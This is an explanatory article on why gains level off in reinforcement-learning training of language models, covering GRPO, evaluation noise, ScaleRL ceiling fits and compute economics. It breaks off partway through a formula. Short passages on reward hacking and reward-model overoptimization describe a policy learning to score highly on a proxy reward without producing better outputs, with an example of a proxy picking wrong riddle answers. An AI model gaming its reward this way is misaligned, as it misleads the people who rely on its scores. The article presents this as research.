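# Diminishing returns in reward-based training: telling a training plateau from a saturated metric

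## What it means for training gains to level off

Reward-based training, which most researchers call reinforcement learning (RL), improves a language model after its initial training on text. The model produces outputs, a program or a second model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers use RL to get models to solve competition mathematics, repair software and answer in ways that people prefer, and they spend heavily on it. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) notes a more than tenfold increase in RL compute between OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3.

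Measured gains usually come quickly at first, then slow until the curve looks flat. The model may have stopped improving, or it may still be improving in ways the test can no longer measure. Confusing the two leads a team either to stop a run while the model is still improving or to waste compute after it has stopped.

### One training step

RL researchers call the model in training the *policy*, because it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs for any prompt. Each training step starts with a batch of problems. For each problem, the policy generates several complete outputs, or *rollouts*, by random sampling, so they differ. Each rollout receives a score, the *reward*. The optimizer then makes the tokens (word pieces) of above-average rollouts a little more probable and those of below-average rollouts a little less so. The next step repeats this with the updated policy.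 *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on a reasoning model, describes a run of 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question.

In this loop, the policy trains only on its own solutions, so if all 16 attempts at a problem fail, the optimizer has no success to reinforce.

The reward can come from a *reward model*, a separate network trained on human or AI preferences to predict how good an output is. DeepSeek trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses, using another of its models to pick the better response in each pair. A *verifiable reward* comes from a program that runs tests on code or compares a final answer with the known one. In its simplest form, the reward is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise (*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, 2026).

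A reward model can score outputs that have no answer key, such as essays or advice. But its score is a prediction, so a policy can learn during training to produce outputs that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek's researchers gave this as a reason for not using reward models in their reasoning training. A verifiable reward is harder to exploit, but it covers only what the program checks. If the program checks only the final number, a nonsensical derivation that ends in the right one gets full marks.

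"Above average" needs a definition, and the most common one comes from GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a method introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares each rollout only with the other rollouts for the same problem. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r_1 to r_G, the *advantage* of rollout i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Take 16 rollouts of which 4 are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in the rollout, and a negative one lowers it. Because a group with identical rewards has a standard deviation of zero, implementations need a safeguard against dividing by it, such as the small positive floor under the denominator in *OR Else* (2026).

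With this division, if only 1 of the 16 rollouts is correct, its advantage is about +3.87, more than twice that of a correct rollout in the earlier example. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this as a bias towards questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. Some variants of GRPO therefore drop the division, but this gives less weight to rare successes on hard questions, which may be the ones worth learning from.

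GRPO also restrains the update. It clips the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, so that changing the policy too much in one step brings no further gain in the objective. In its original form, it also subtracts a penalty for *KL divergence* from a reference model, usually the model training started from. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a policy π and a reference model π_ref, it is the sum, over all possible outputs y, of π(y) × ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which is zero when the two distributions are identical. Many later recipes omit the penalty, but KL divergence is still a useful measure of how far training has moved the model.

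A related quantity, *policy entropy*, measures how varied the policy's choices are. It equals minus the sum of π(y) × ln π(y). Suppose a model gives only two answers to a question, A and B, each half the time. Its entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69. After some training, it gives A 90% of the time and B 10%. The entropy has fallen to about 0.33, and the KL divergence from the starting model has risen from zero to about 0.37. If the policy ends up giving A every time, its entropy is zero and all 16 rollouts give the same answer. For real models, researchers usually compute entropy at each token and average the results.

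### Diminishing returns, plateaus and saturated metrics

People use "levelling off" for at least three situations.

*Diminishing returns* means that each further unit of training compute still produces some improvement, but less than the last. The phrase is incomplete without a unit, since a run can show diminishing returns per GPU-hour (one hour of work by one graphics processor) while showing constant returns per doubling of GPU-hours.

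A *plateau* is a stretch of training in which the ability being trained has stopped improving, permanently or temporarily. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) distinguishes this from diminishing returns, describing a run with "sharply diminishing returns" that ended "without having plateaued". The model was still completing new stages of its curriculum, but the training needed for each one was rising steeply.

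*Metric saturation* means that a measure can no longer register further improvement, whether or not the model is still improving. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark (a standard public test) as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level the benchmark appears to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to that level, the paper calls this stagnation, which can come from noise or from a limit that current models share and later ones may overcome. The definition concerns competing models on a leaderboard, but it also applies to successive checkpoints (saved copies) of one model in training.

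A plateau and a saturated metric can occur separately or together. A model that stays at 40% on a sound test, with hard but solvable problems left, has reached a plateau even though the metric isn't saturated. A model that scores 99% on school arithmetic has saturated that test but may still be getting steadily better at olympiad problems it hasn't been tested on. A model can also stop learning at about the same time as it saturates its test, in which case switching to a harder test will reveal the existing plateau.

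### How the choice of scale misleads

Consider an invented run that gains exactly 3 percentage points with every doubling of compute.

| GPU-hours | Score | Points gained per extra 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | – |
| 2,000 | 43% | 3.0 |
| 4,000 | 46% | 1.5 |
| 8,000 | 49% | 0.75 |
| 16,000 | 52% | 0.38 |
| 32,000 | 55% | 0.19 |
| 64,000 | 58% | 0.09 |

On a chart with a linear compute axis, the curve rises 15 points across the left half and 3 across the right half, which most readers would call flat. On a logarithmic axis, where each doubling of compute takes up the same width, the same seven numbers form a straight line with no sign of slowing.

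The logarithmic chart can mislead in the other direction. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* notes that a straight line on a logarithmic axis means cost rises roughly exponentially with each further percentage point. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* applies this to a chart from OpenAI's release of o1. The caption said performance improved smoothly with compute, but the smooth line showed logarithmic returns. Both charts of the invented run are accurate, but the linear one is better for deciding whether the next 1,000 hours are worth paying for, and the logarithmic one is better for judging whether the trend has broken.

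A stated threshold helps in judging whether gains have leveled off. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) call remaining growth weak when the right-hand edge of the curve rises by less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in compute. They study the compute a model uses while answering, but the same threshold is easy to apply to training. The invented run gains about 10 points per tenfold increase, so by this standard it is far from a plateau, however it looks on a linear chart.

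The vertical axis is also a problem, because a pass rate cannot exceed 100% and two points are harder to gain near the top than in the middle. One way to correct for this is to convert the rate p into *log-odds*, ln(p/(1 − p)). At 95% the odds of success are 19 to 1, and at 97% they are about 32 to 1, an increase by a factor of 1.7. Starting from 50%, where the odds are 1 to 1, the same increase gives about 63%. So a rise from 95% to 97% equals, in log-odds, a rise from 50% to about 63%, though it looks much smaller in the raw scores.

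Measuring progress in log-odds assumes that 100% is attainable. If 3% of the test items have wrong answer keys, a model at 97% has solved everything solvable, but its log-odds make it look as though it can still improve.

### How much of a curve is noise

Even a perfectly steady model will produce a wobbling curve, because a test is a sample. If a model solves problems of some kind at a true rate p, and the test consists of n such problems with one attempt at each, the standard error of the measured pass rate is

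sqrt(p(1 − p)/n)

At a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points on 30 problems and about 2 points on 500. Comparing two checkpoints increases the error because both scores are uncertain. If each checkpoint is tested on a separate set of 30 problems, the standard error of the difference is about 13 points, so a true gain of 10 points could easily show up as a flat line or a decline.

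The formula also quantifies metric saturation. With two independent measurements on 500 problems, a rise from 50% to 63% is about four times its standard error, which makes it easy to detect. A rise from 95% to 97% is the same size in log-odds but only about 1.6 times its standard error, so a cautious reader would not count it as a gain.

Letting the model attempt each problem several times and averaging the results removes only part of the error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance (the square of the standard error) into chance in the model's answers and chance in which problems are on the test. Repeated attempts reduce only the first. In his worked example, the model's chance of solving each problem is spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Four attempts per problem then halve the variance, and more attempts can remove at most two thirds of it. On 30 problems, four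 attempts reduce the standard error from 9 points to 6.5, and further attempts cannot bring it below about 5.

Testing checkpoints from a single training run on the same problems makes the comparison more precise without requiring more problems or attempts. Miller recommends this approach, and analysing the difference on each problem, so that an unusually hard set of problems affects both scores. Under the same assumptions, with 16 attempts per problem on 30 problems, the standard error of the difference between two checkpoints is about 8 points if each is tested on a separate set. It drops to about 2.6 points if both are tested on the same set and each problem is equally difficult for both. For real checkpoints, the standard error will fall between these two figures, because training helps on some problems more than on others.

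Repeated attempts also allow a different question: can the model solve the problem at all? *Pass@1* is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, and *pass@k* the chance of solving it in at least one of k attempts. For one problem with a success rate of p per attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@1 is 10%, its pass@8 is 57% and its pass@64 is 99.9%. If training raises that chance to 50%, pass@1 increases fivefold, while pass@64 barely changes because it was already close to 100%. The training curve for the same model and problem can therefore be steep or flat, depending on k.

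A test's pass@k is the average of the pass@k values for its individual problems. If a test has one problem at 20% and another at 0%, its average pass@1 is 10%. Applying the formula to that average would give a pass@16 of 81%, but the correct figure is 49%, because extra attempts don't help with the problem at 0%.

### Four places where a flat curve can originate

Gains may level off because of the limits of the model's ability. The policy may already perform as well as a model of its size and earlier training can, or the remaining problems may be so hard that no rollout ever succeeds. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about RL on small budgets, Verma (2026) advises readers who see a flat solve rate and a nonzero reward to check first whether the task is within the model's reach.

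The training procedure can stall a model that could still improve. The updates may be too small or too erratic, or the policy's entropy may have fallen so low that it no longer explores. Khatri and colleagues fitted curves to runs with different settings and concluded that even the level at which a curve flattens depends partly on the training recipe.

Training gains can also level off because of the reward. In *reward saturation*, the policy earns nearly full marks on its training problems, so most groups contain only correct rollouts. *Too Correct to Learn* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that GRPO's advantage then vanishes. The training score is flat because it is near its maximum, and it is a poor guide to what the model can do on a *held-out set*, the problems that researchers keep out of training and use only for measurement. The reward can also be inaccurate, in which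 case the training score may keep rising while the held-out score stays flat or falls.

Finally, the test itself may make gains appear to level off. It may have too few problems, too few hard ones, or wrong answer keys. McFadyen and colleagues also warn that an apparent plateau can come from timeouts or from a cap on the number of turns a model may take. If a model has learned to reason at greater length, its score won't benefit on a test that stops it early.

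All four can produce the same horizontal line, so identifying the cause requires a second measurement, such as a harder test on the same checkpoints or a count of the training problems that the model still solves on some attempts and fails on others.

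## ScaleRL: estimating the ceiling from the training curve

If training curves have a predictable shape, researchers can estimate where a run will level off before it gets there. In October 2025, Khatri and colleagues, a team led by Meta, tested this with more than 400,000 GPU-hours of RL runs. They fitted one formula to the results and combined the best settings into a recipe they named ScaleRL.

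### The formula

The formula gives the pass rate R after C GPU-hours of training:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R0 is the pass rate at the start. A is the *asymptote*, the level the curve approaches as compute grows without limit, so A − R0 is the most the run can gain. Cmid is the compute at which the run has made half of that gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises around that point. The curve is S-shaped, or sigmoid, on a logarithmic compute axis.

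In this example, A = 0.61 and B = 2 are close to the fitted values for ScaleRL, and R0 = 0.30 and Cmid = 2,000 GPU-hours are illustrative assumptions.

| GPU-hours | Share of total gain | Pass rate | Points added by the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 36.2% | – |
| 2,000 | 50% | 45.5% | 9.3 |
| 4,000 | 80% | 54.8% | 9.3 |
| 8,000 | 94% | 59.2% | 4.4 |
| 16,000 | 98% | 60.5% | 1.3 |
| 32,000 | 99.6% | 60.9% | 0.4 |

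Doubling the compute three times from 2,000 hours adds about 9 points, then 4, then 1. Past about 11,000 hours, the run is within one point of its ceiling, so more compute cannot add a full point.

B is easier to interpret in terms of odds. If f is the share of the total gain made so far, the formula rearranges to f/(1 − f) = (C/Cmid)^B. With B = 2, each doubling of compute multiplies the odds f/(1 − f) by four. The odds are 1 to 1 at 2,000 hours, 4 to 1 at 4,000 and 16 to 1 at 8,000. A run with B = 2 therefore goes from 10% to 90% of its total gain as compute increases ninefold. This shape, a steep climb followed by a long flat stretch, matters for the later comparison with OpenAI's published curves.

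### Fitting half a run and checking the rest

Most of the experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter (8B) model on mathematics problems with known answers. Khatri and colleagues held out 1,000 randomly chosen problems from a collection of about 53,000 and trained on the rest. Every 100 steps, they had the model attempt each held-out problem 16 times and recorded the average pass rate.

Every point on the curve comes from 16,000 attempts on the same problems, so the curve is fairly smooth. If the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the problems, randomness in its answers adds a standard error of only about 0.3 percentage points.

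The fits exclude roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass through the training problems. Scores climb quickly and almost linearly in that stretch, and the less stable recipes sometimes flatten too early. A sigmoid fitted to that part would reflect start-up effects.

For the main comparisons, the researchers fitted the formula to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended the curve to 16,000. The extended curve closely matched the actual results. Three independent runs of the same recipe gave values of A that varied by at most 0.015, so the researchers treat ±0.02 as the margin of error. On this evidence, two recipes with fitted ceilings of 0.60 and 0.61 are equally good in the long run.

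The largest ScaleRL run used 100,000 GPU-hours. Fitting the curve to the first 50,000 hours gave a ceiling of A = 0.645, and the remaining points followed the forecast. Refitting on the whole run raised the estimate only to 0.655.

This is a good result, but the test was easier than the number of hours suggests. According to the fitted coefficients, the run had made about 93% of its total gain by 50,000 hours and about 98% by 100,000, so the forecast had to predict only about 5% of the gain. Similarly, in the 16,000-hour runs, ScaleRL went from about 90% to 97% of its gain in the half that the fit had not used. Neither test shows that a fit to data from early in the steep part of the curve would give the right ceiling.

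The estimate also depends on the choice of formula. Studies of the initial training of language models usually fit a power law, which here would be R = A − D/C^B, where D is a constant. When Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the same 100,000-hour run, using data from 1,500 to 50,000 hours, the estimated ceiling was 1.0, a perfect score. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered the estimate to 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 in both cases.

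The sigmoid and the power law nearly coincide at high compute, because when C is much larger than Cmid, the sigmoid reduces to A − (A − R0) × Cmid^B / C^B, which is a power law. They differ in the early and middle parts of the run, where the data follow an S-shape that a power law can't match, so the fitted ceiling comes out too high. The power law gave the right ceiling only when the researchers fitted it to late data, such as 30,000 to 60,000 hours, and by then most of the compute has been used. Anyone fitting a ceiling can test it by dropping some early points and refitting. If the asymptote moves a lot, the estimate is unreliable.

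### What raised the ceiling and what only raised the speed

Numerical precision had a surprisingly large effect on the fitted ceiling. In these RL systems, one program generates the rollouts and another computes the updates, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The update uses the ratio of these probabilities, so small rounding differences distort it. Computing the model's final layer at 32-bit precision in both programs reduced the mismatch, and the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

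The loss function (the quantity that the optimizer minimizes) also affected the ceiling. The starting recipe used the loss from DAPO, a variant of GRPO whose clipping can drop a token from the update. An alternative called CISPO caps the token's weight but keeps the token in the update, and it reached a clearly higher ceiling. With DAPO's loss, changing the clipping limit was enough to change A.

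Batch size and output length also moved the ceiling, at a price in speed. These are the fitted values for some of the longer runs:

| Run | Cmid (GPU-hours) | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, 768 rollouts per step | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Batch of 512 | 2,818 | 1.77 | 0.605 |
| Batch of 2,048 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Outputs of up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
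| Llama 4 Scout, a larger model | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

The run with longer outputs needs more than four times as much compute as the standard run to get halfway from its starting pass rate to its ceiling. If both 8B runs start from the illustrative pass rate of 0.30, then after 16,000 GPU-hours the standard run is at about 60% and the long-output run is at about 53%. The fitted curves don't cross until about 35,000 GPU-hours, so a team that compared the runs at 16,000 would pick the standard recipe, which has the lower ceiling.

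Several other choices, including how the loss is averaged over tokens, how advantages are scaled, and whether long outputs are penalized, mainly changed how quickly a run approached its ceiling. Letting some GPUs generate rollouts continuously while others train cuts idle time, and its benefit was also mostly a faster approach to the ceiling. Dropping groups whose rollouts all receive the same reward raised the fitted ceiling in a short comparison but made no clear difference to it in longer ones.

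Those longer comparisons also complicate the findings about precision and loss functions. Khatri and colleagues took the finished ScaleRL recipe, reversed one choice at a time, and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Nearly all the ceilings fell within the ±0.02 margin. Going back to lower precision made little difference for the 8B model. With DAPO's loss, the model reached a similar ceiling but approached it more slowly (B of 1.77 instead of 2.01).

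So the rise from 0.52 to 0.61 is the effect of precision within a weaker recipe, and it won't necessarily appear in others. According to the researchers, DAPO-style losses are more sensitive to numerical errors, so the precision fix matters less with a better loss. They still recommend the fix because it helped with Llama 4 Scout. There may also be a statistical reason. Most of the early comparisons lasted only 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, and a run on ScaleRL's curve has made only about 70% of its gain by then. Ceilings estimated from such short runs are less certain than the ±0.02 margin suggests, because that margin comes from runs four times as long.

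Some runs never reached a ceiling because they broke down first. The starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of its outputs were hitting the length limit. At the standard batch size, scores usually fell when 10 to 15% of outputs were truncated, and did not recover without intervention. A sigmoid can only rise, so it cannot describe such a run, and fitting one to data that ends just before the breakdown would give a ceiling the run will never reach. The share of truncated outputs is a simple warning sign to log alongside the reward.

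### A plateau on one test and progress on another

In runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stagnated early while scores on the held-out problems were still rising. Whether a team saw a plateau would therefore have depended on which scores it watched.

Both would have been partly right. The model was still getting better at problems like the ones it trained on, but the improvement had stopped carrying over to outside benchmarks. Those benchmarks had not saturated, since runs with larger batches kept improving on them. Comparing the run with a second one that had one setting changed showed that the training procedure was at fault.

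Khatri and colleagues chose held-out problems from the training collection because scores on them are easier to predict, so the ceiling in their formula applies to that collection. They observed a general correlation between held-out and outside scores, but they leave open how far the forecasts extend to other kinds of problems.

### What the ceiling belongs to

The ceiling of A = 0.61 is specific to this combination of model, recipe and problems. It is not the most that an 8B model can do, because in other fits the same model has a ceiling of 0.645 with larger batches or longer outputs.

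The limit may instead have come from the test. If 39% of the held-out problems had wrong answer keys, the curve would look the same as if 39% were too hard for the model, so fitting the curve can't separate the two cases.

In this study, comparison with a second model helps tell a training plateau from a saturated metric. Llama 4 Scout's fitted ceiling on the held-out mathematics problems is 0.71, and its run nearly reached that score. The test therefore allowed scores at least ten points above the standard 8B run's ceiling, so it did not cause that run's plateau. What limits Scout at 0.71 is unknown. It might be hard problems, wrong answer keys, an answer checker that rejects correct answers in unusual notation, or the length limit.

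In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) give more evidence that a ceiling depends on more than the model. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on 48,000 mathematics problems and fitted the ScaleRL formula to its scores on several benchmarks. On the 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, the fitted ceiling was 26.2%. In another run, they added 5,000 coding problems to the training set. The fitted ceiling rose to 35.8%, and after 200 steps the model scored 31.4%, which is above the first run's fitted ceiling.

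An AIME set has only 30 problems, so this difference alone would be weak evidence. But the same researchers trained the base model without RL to imitate 40,000 solutions by a larger model, and that version scored 48.7%. Neither the size of the model nor the test can therefore explain a ceiling of 26%, though a team with only the first curve could not have known that.

### A straight line instead of a ceiling

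Many training runs end long before a ceiling comes into view, and for these a simpler formula may do. The log-linear law says that every doubling of compute adds the same number of points:

R = R0 + b × ln(C/Cref)

Here b is the slope, and Cref is the compute at which the line passes through the starting score. The line has no asymptote and eventually exceeds 100%, so it can hold only over a limited range.

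The earlier worked example shows why the two laws are hard to tell apart. The sigmoid gives 36.2%, 45.5% and 54.8% at 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 GPU-hours. These three points lie exactly on a straight line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis. Extending the line predicts 64% at 8,000 GPU-hours and 73% at 16,000, whereas the sigmoid gives 59% and 61%. A team that stopped at 4,000 GPU-hours would have no evidence for preferring either forecast.

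Cheng and colleagues compared the two laws on real runs. They fitted both to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, using nearly twice the compute, to check the forecasts. Both laws fitted the first 200 steps very well, and their curves were often nearly indistinguishable over that range. After step 200, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line. The run on mathematics and code began to flatten, and the sigmoid predicted its later scores better, while the straight line overshot them by a growing margin.

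Forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for scores averaged over benchmarks, but less reliable for coding and planning, where scores fluctuated during training. This test was harder than the one ScaleRL passed because most of these benchmarks differ from the training problems, but it covered only a doubling of compute.

These runs show that a formula can fit a training curve well and still give an unreliable ceiling. For the run trained only on mathematics, the fitted ceiling on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, was 100%, although the model scored only 35.3% after 200 steps. The fitted halfway point was more than a million GPU-hours. The data showed no visible bend, so there was no basis for estimating a ceiling.

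The estimated ceiling can depend on the unit of compute. For the run on mathematics and code, the LiveCodeBench ceiling is 48.5% if compute is measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% if it is measured in training steps. The model scored 36.7% after 200 steps, so it had 11.8 points left to gain by the first estimate and 1.3 by the second. Cheng and colleagues report that the two units lead to similar conclusions overall, which is true of the short-term forecasts but not of this ceiling.

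They also offer a theoretical reason why both laws fit. In their simplified model of training, the policy first picks a strategy for a problem and then carries it out. RL makes rewarded strategies more likely. Once the policy carries out its strategies with a stable success rate, further gains come only from picking valid strategies more often. Over a limited range of compute, both the sigmoid and the straight line closely approximate the resulting curve. The proof assumes a single training problem and positive transfer to the test problems, so it is a plausible explanation of why simple curves fit, but it doesn't justify extending either one far beyond the data.

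### Larger models and repeated problems

A third formula comes from Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, presented at ACL 2026, a conference on computational linguistics. They trained Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems and tested them on 500 others. Their formula concerns the failure rate L, the share of test problems that a model gets wrong:

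log L = −k × log C + E

E sets the starting level, and k measures how efficiently a model turns compute into fewer failures. For a model with N parameters, they find that k = Kmax/(1 + N0/N), so k increases with N but approaches a limit, Kmax.

One of Tan and colleagues' fits for the base models has Kmax = 0.152 and N0 = 17.4 billion. For a 7B model, this gives k of about 0.044, so ten times as much compute removes about 10% of the remaining failures. The figure is about 20% for a 32B model and 25% for a 72B model, and would be about 30% for an infinitely large model. They call this a saturation trend because the benefit of using a bigger model levels off, which is unrelated to a plateau during a training run.

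Their law has no ceiling below 100%. Under it, a 72B model that fails half the problems would fail about 38% with ten times the compute, about 28% with a hundred times, and so on towards zero. In ScaleRL's terms, this is a power law with A fixed at 1, the value Khatri and colleagues rejected for their longest run.

The difference in training length probably explains much of the disagreement. The Qwen2.5 runs lasted about 100 steps, while the longest ScaleRL run lasted 7,400. A curve that will eventually bend can look like an unbounded power law for its first 100 steps. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues describe an alternative S-shaped curve with a minimum failure rate that depends on model size, and it also fits their data well. Their power law also described Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, so it is less likely to be a quirk of one model family, but this does not show whether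 the curves level off with longer training.

The study also tested whether running out of fresh problems makes gains level off. The researchers fixed the total amount of training and varied how often a 7B model saw each problem. Up to 25 repetitions caused no significant loss in performance, but at 100 the model began to overfit, adapting to the training problems at the expense of new ones. A flat curve after three or four passes through the data is therefore unlikely to come from repetition alone.

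Results on other subjects again depended on the test. Scores on external mathematics benchmarks rose during training, scores on code and science hardly moved, and some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. The code and science scores stayed flat because training on mathematics taught the models little that helped with either subject, so more compute would have been a poor way to raise those scores.

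### The price of each tenfold increase

A training run can become uneconomical even while its curve is still rising steadily. Toby Ord makes this case in his November 2025 paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, using charts that OpenAI published with its reasoning models.

The charts for o1 show AIME scores against two kinds of compute, both on logarithmic axes. A hundredfold increase in RL training compute raised the score from about 33% to 66%. A hundredfold increase in inference compute, which the model spends on reasoning before it answers, raised it from about 20% to 80%. The training line is about half as steep, so at that rate RL would need a 10,000-fold increase to go from 20% to 80%. A later chart of o1 and o3 together shows a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

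Ord checks this against the number of tokens the models use. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL compute as o1, and o3 needs only about a third of the tokens to reach the same score. Using ten times as much RL compute therefore improves the score about as much as using three times as much inference compute. The step from o3 to GPT-5 looks similar but is weaker evidence, because OpenAI has not said how much RL compute it used for GPT-5 and Ord has to assume another tenfold increase.

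Ord's main point is that each tenfold increase in RL adds more to total training compute as RL's share grows. When RL used about 1% as much compute as initial training, a tenfold increase raised the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the compute of initial training, or about 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as initial training, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times that amount, a 5.5-fold increase. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached this point by July 2025. Ord therefore expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability, from a further 10- or 100-fold increase in RL, before scaling RL required large increases in total compute.

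He also estimates how much more RL it would take to match the improvement from one numbered GPT generation to the next. Each generation used about 100 times more initial training compute than the last, which two earlier studies equate with about 1,000 times more inference. Doubling the number of tenfold steps, from three to six, gives a millionfold increase in RL, which is out of reach.

OpenAI's charts show the logarithmic returns described earlier, with no plateau. The score rises by about 16 points per tenfold increase, both within o1's training and over the whole range from o1 to o3. In log-odds, the gain per tenfold increase is about 0.69 within o1's training and 0.76 over the whole range, so the trend shows no sign of slowing.

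OpenAI's charts also look quite different from a ScaleRL curve. With B close to 2, a ScaleRL run makes most of its gain within one tenfold increase in compute and then flattens, whereas OpenAI's line keeps climbing through four tenfold increases. This may be partly because the tests differ. OpenAI may also have changed its recipe, problems or starting model along the way, so that the line joins pieces of several S-curves, each with a higher ceiling than the last. OpenAI has not published enough detail to check.

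### Replies, and the evidence from 2026

Some critics accept the slopes but reject the comparison with inference. They argue that an older model given 100 times more thinking time does not simply catch up with a newer one, because its inference curve flattens at a lower level. On this view, RL's main benefit is raising that level. Ord agrees that RL lets models use much longer reasoning, and regards this as its largest contribution. But users must pay for the longer reasoning every time they run the model. The remaining dispute is whether customers will pay much more for a model that can handle longer and more valuable tasks.

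Another objection concerns the cause of the shallow slope. Ord links it to RL extracting over 10,000 times less information per unit of compute than initial training does. But a constant factor only shifts a curve sideways on a logarithmic axis, without changing its slope. The slope would become shallower only if RL became less efficient as training went on.

Growing output length could have that effect. Suppose a model's answers get longer in proportion to the number of training steps. Total compute then grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times more compute allows only 10 times more steps. If ability rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, the slope against compute is half what it would be with answers of constant length. If this explanation is right, developers could partly fix the problem by limiting output length, as ScaleRL does by interrupting overlong reasoning.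 In the ScaleRL runs, however, a tighter limit gave a lower ceiling.

The millionfold estimate is the weakest part of the argument. It chains rough conversion rates and raises the result to a high power, which magnifies small errors. The conversion implies that 100-fold growth in initial training corresponds to 100^3-fold, or millionfold, growth in RL. With an exponent of 2, the answer would be 10,000-fold. All the training slopes come from one company's models on one kind of mathematics test. The ScaleRL experiments also show that changing the recipe can raise a curve without more compute.

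There is little public evidence from 2026. According to Cheng and colleagues, Meta reported log-linear gains in training scores as the number of RL steps grew when it announced its Muse Spark model in April 2026. This fits Ord's description of the slope and counts against the idea that RL had stopped working by then. But these scores are on training problems, and they can rise while scores on other problems stay flat. A log-linear trend also becomes expensive, because each further gain of the same size takes more steps than the last.

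Better frontier models do not settle the question either, because a new release usually combines a new base model, more RL, a better recipe and longer reasoning, and developers rarely publish how much of each they used. The slope he read off OpenAI's charts is well supported for those models on that test, but the forecast that RL is close to its effective limit remains unproven. To test it, a laboratory would have to publish scores for one model at several levels of RL compute, with the number of reasoning tokens held fixed.

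## Learned reward models: the score rises after quality has peaked

ScaleRL's and OpenAI's curves plot correct answers, so a rising curve means that the model solves more problems of the kind tested. A reward model's score can rise without any such improvement. Researchers call this score the *proxy reward* and call the better measure it stands in for the *gold reward*. In *reward-model overoptimization*, the proxy keeps rising while the gold reward levels off and then falls, so a team that plots only the proxy will not see a plateau.

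### A reward model in place of human judges

Measuring this with people is expensive. Each point on the curve needs many human ratings because differences in quality are often small, and fitting a formula takes many points. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by replacing human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. For their experiment, they defined true quality as this model's score, which they could compute for any output.

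The gold model scored pairs of outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers always labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. They set aside 10% of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models on the rest, as a laboratory would train one on human preferences. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and scored its outputs with both the proxy and the gold model. They varied the size of the proxy (from 3 million to 3 billion parameters), the number of comparisons, the size of the policy and the strength of the KL penalty.

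They optimized in two ways. *Best-of-n sampling* draws n answers from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. RL updates the policy, in this case with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the method GRPO is based on.

One prompt in the experiment was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 candidates, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked the right answer, a sponge. With 100 candidates, it picked a sentence about a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. With 30,000 candidates, the proxy picked a sentence about potholes. The gold model scored this at 0.55, higher than the sponge, so it is clearly fallible too. Scores on single prompts are erratic, and the regular pattern appears only in averages over many prompts.

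### Where quality peaks

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence from the starting policy. With d as the square root of that divergence, and the starting policy's score set to zero, the average gold reward R followed these formulas:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

RL: R = d(α − β ln d)

Each method has its own fitted values of the constants α and β. Roughly, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce the gain.

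The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then accurately predicted results for up to 60,000, so it was tested as a forecast and not just fitted to finished runs. The KL divergence for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.9 for 1,000 candidates and 10.0 for 60,000.

The gold reward peaks where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a gold reward of α²/(4β). At twice that distance, the whole gain is gone. For RL, the slope is α − β ln d − β. Setting it to zero gives ln d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

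d = exp(α/β − 1)

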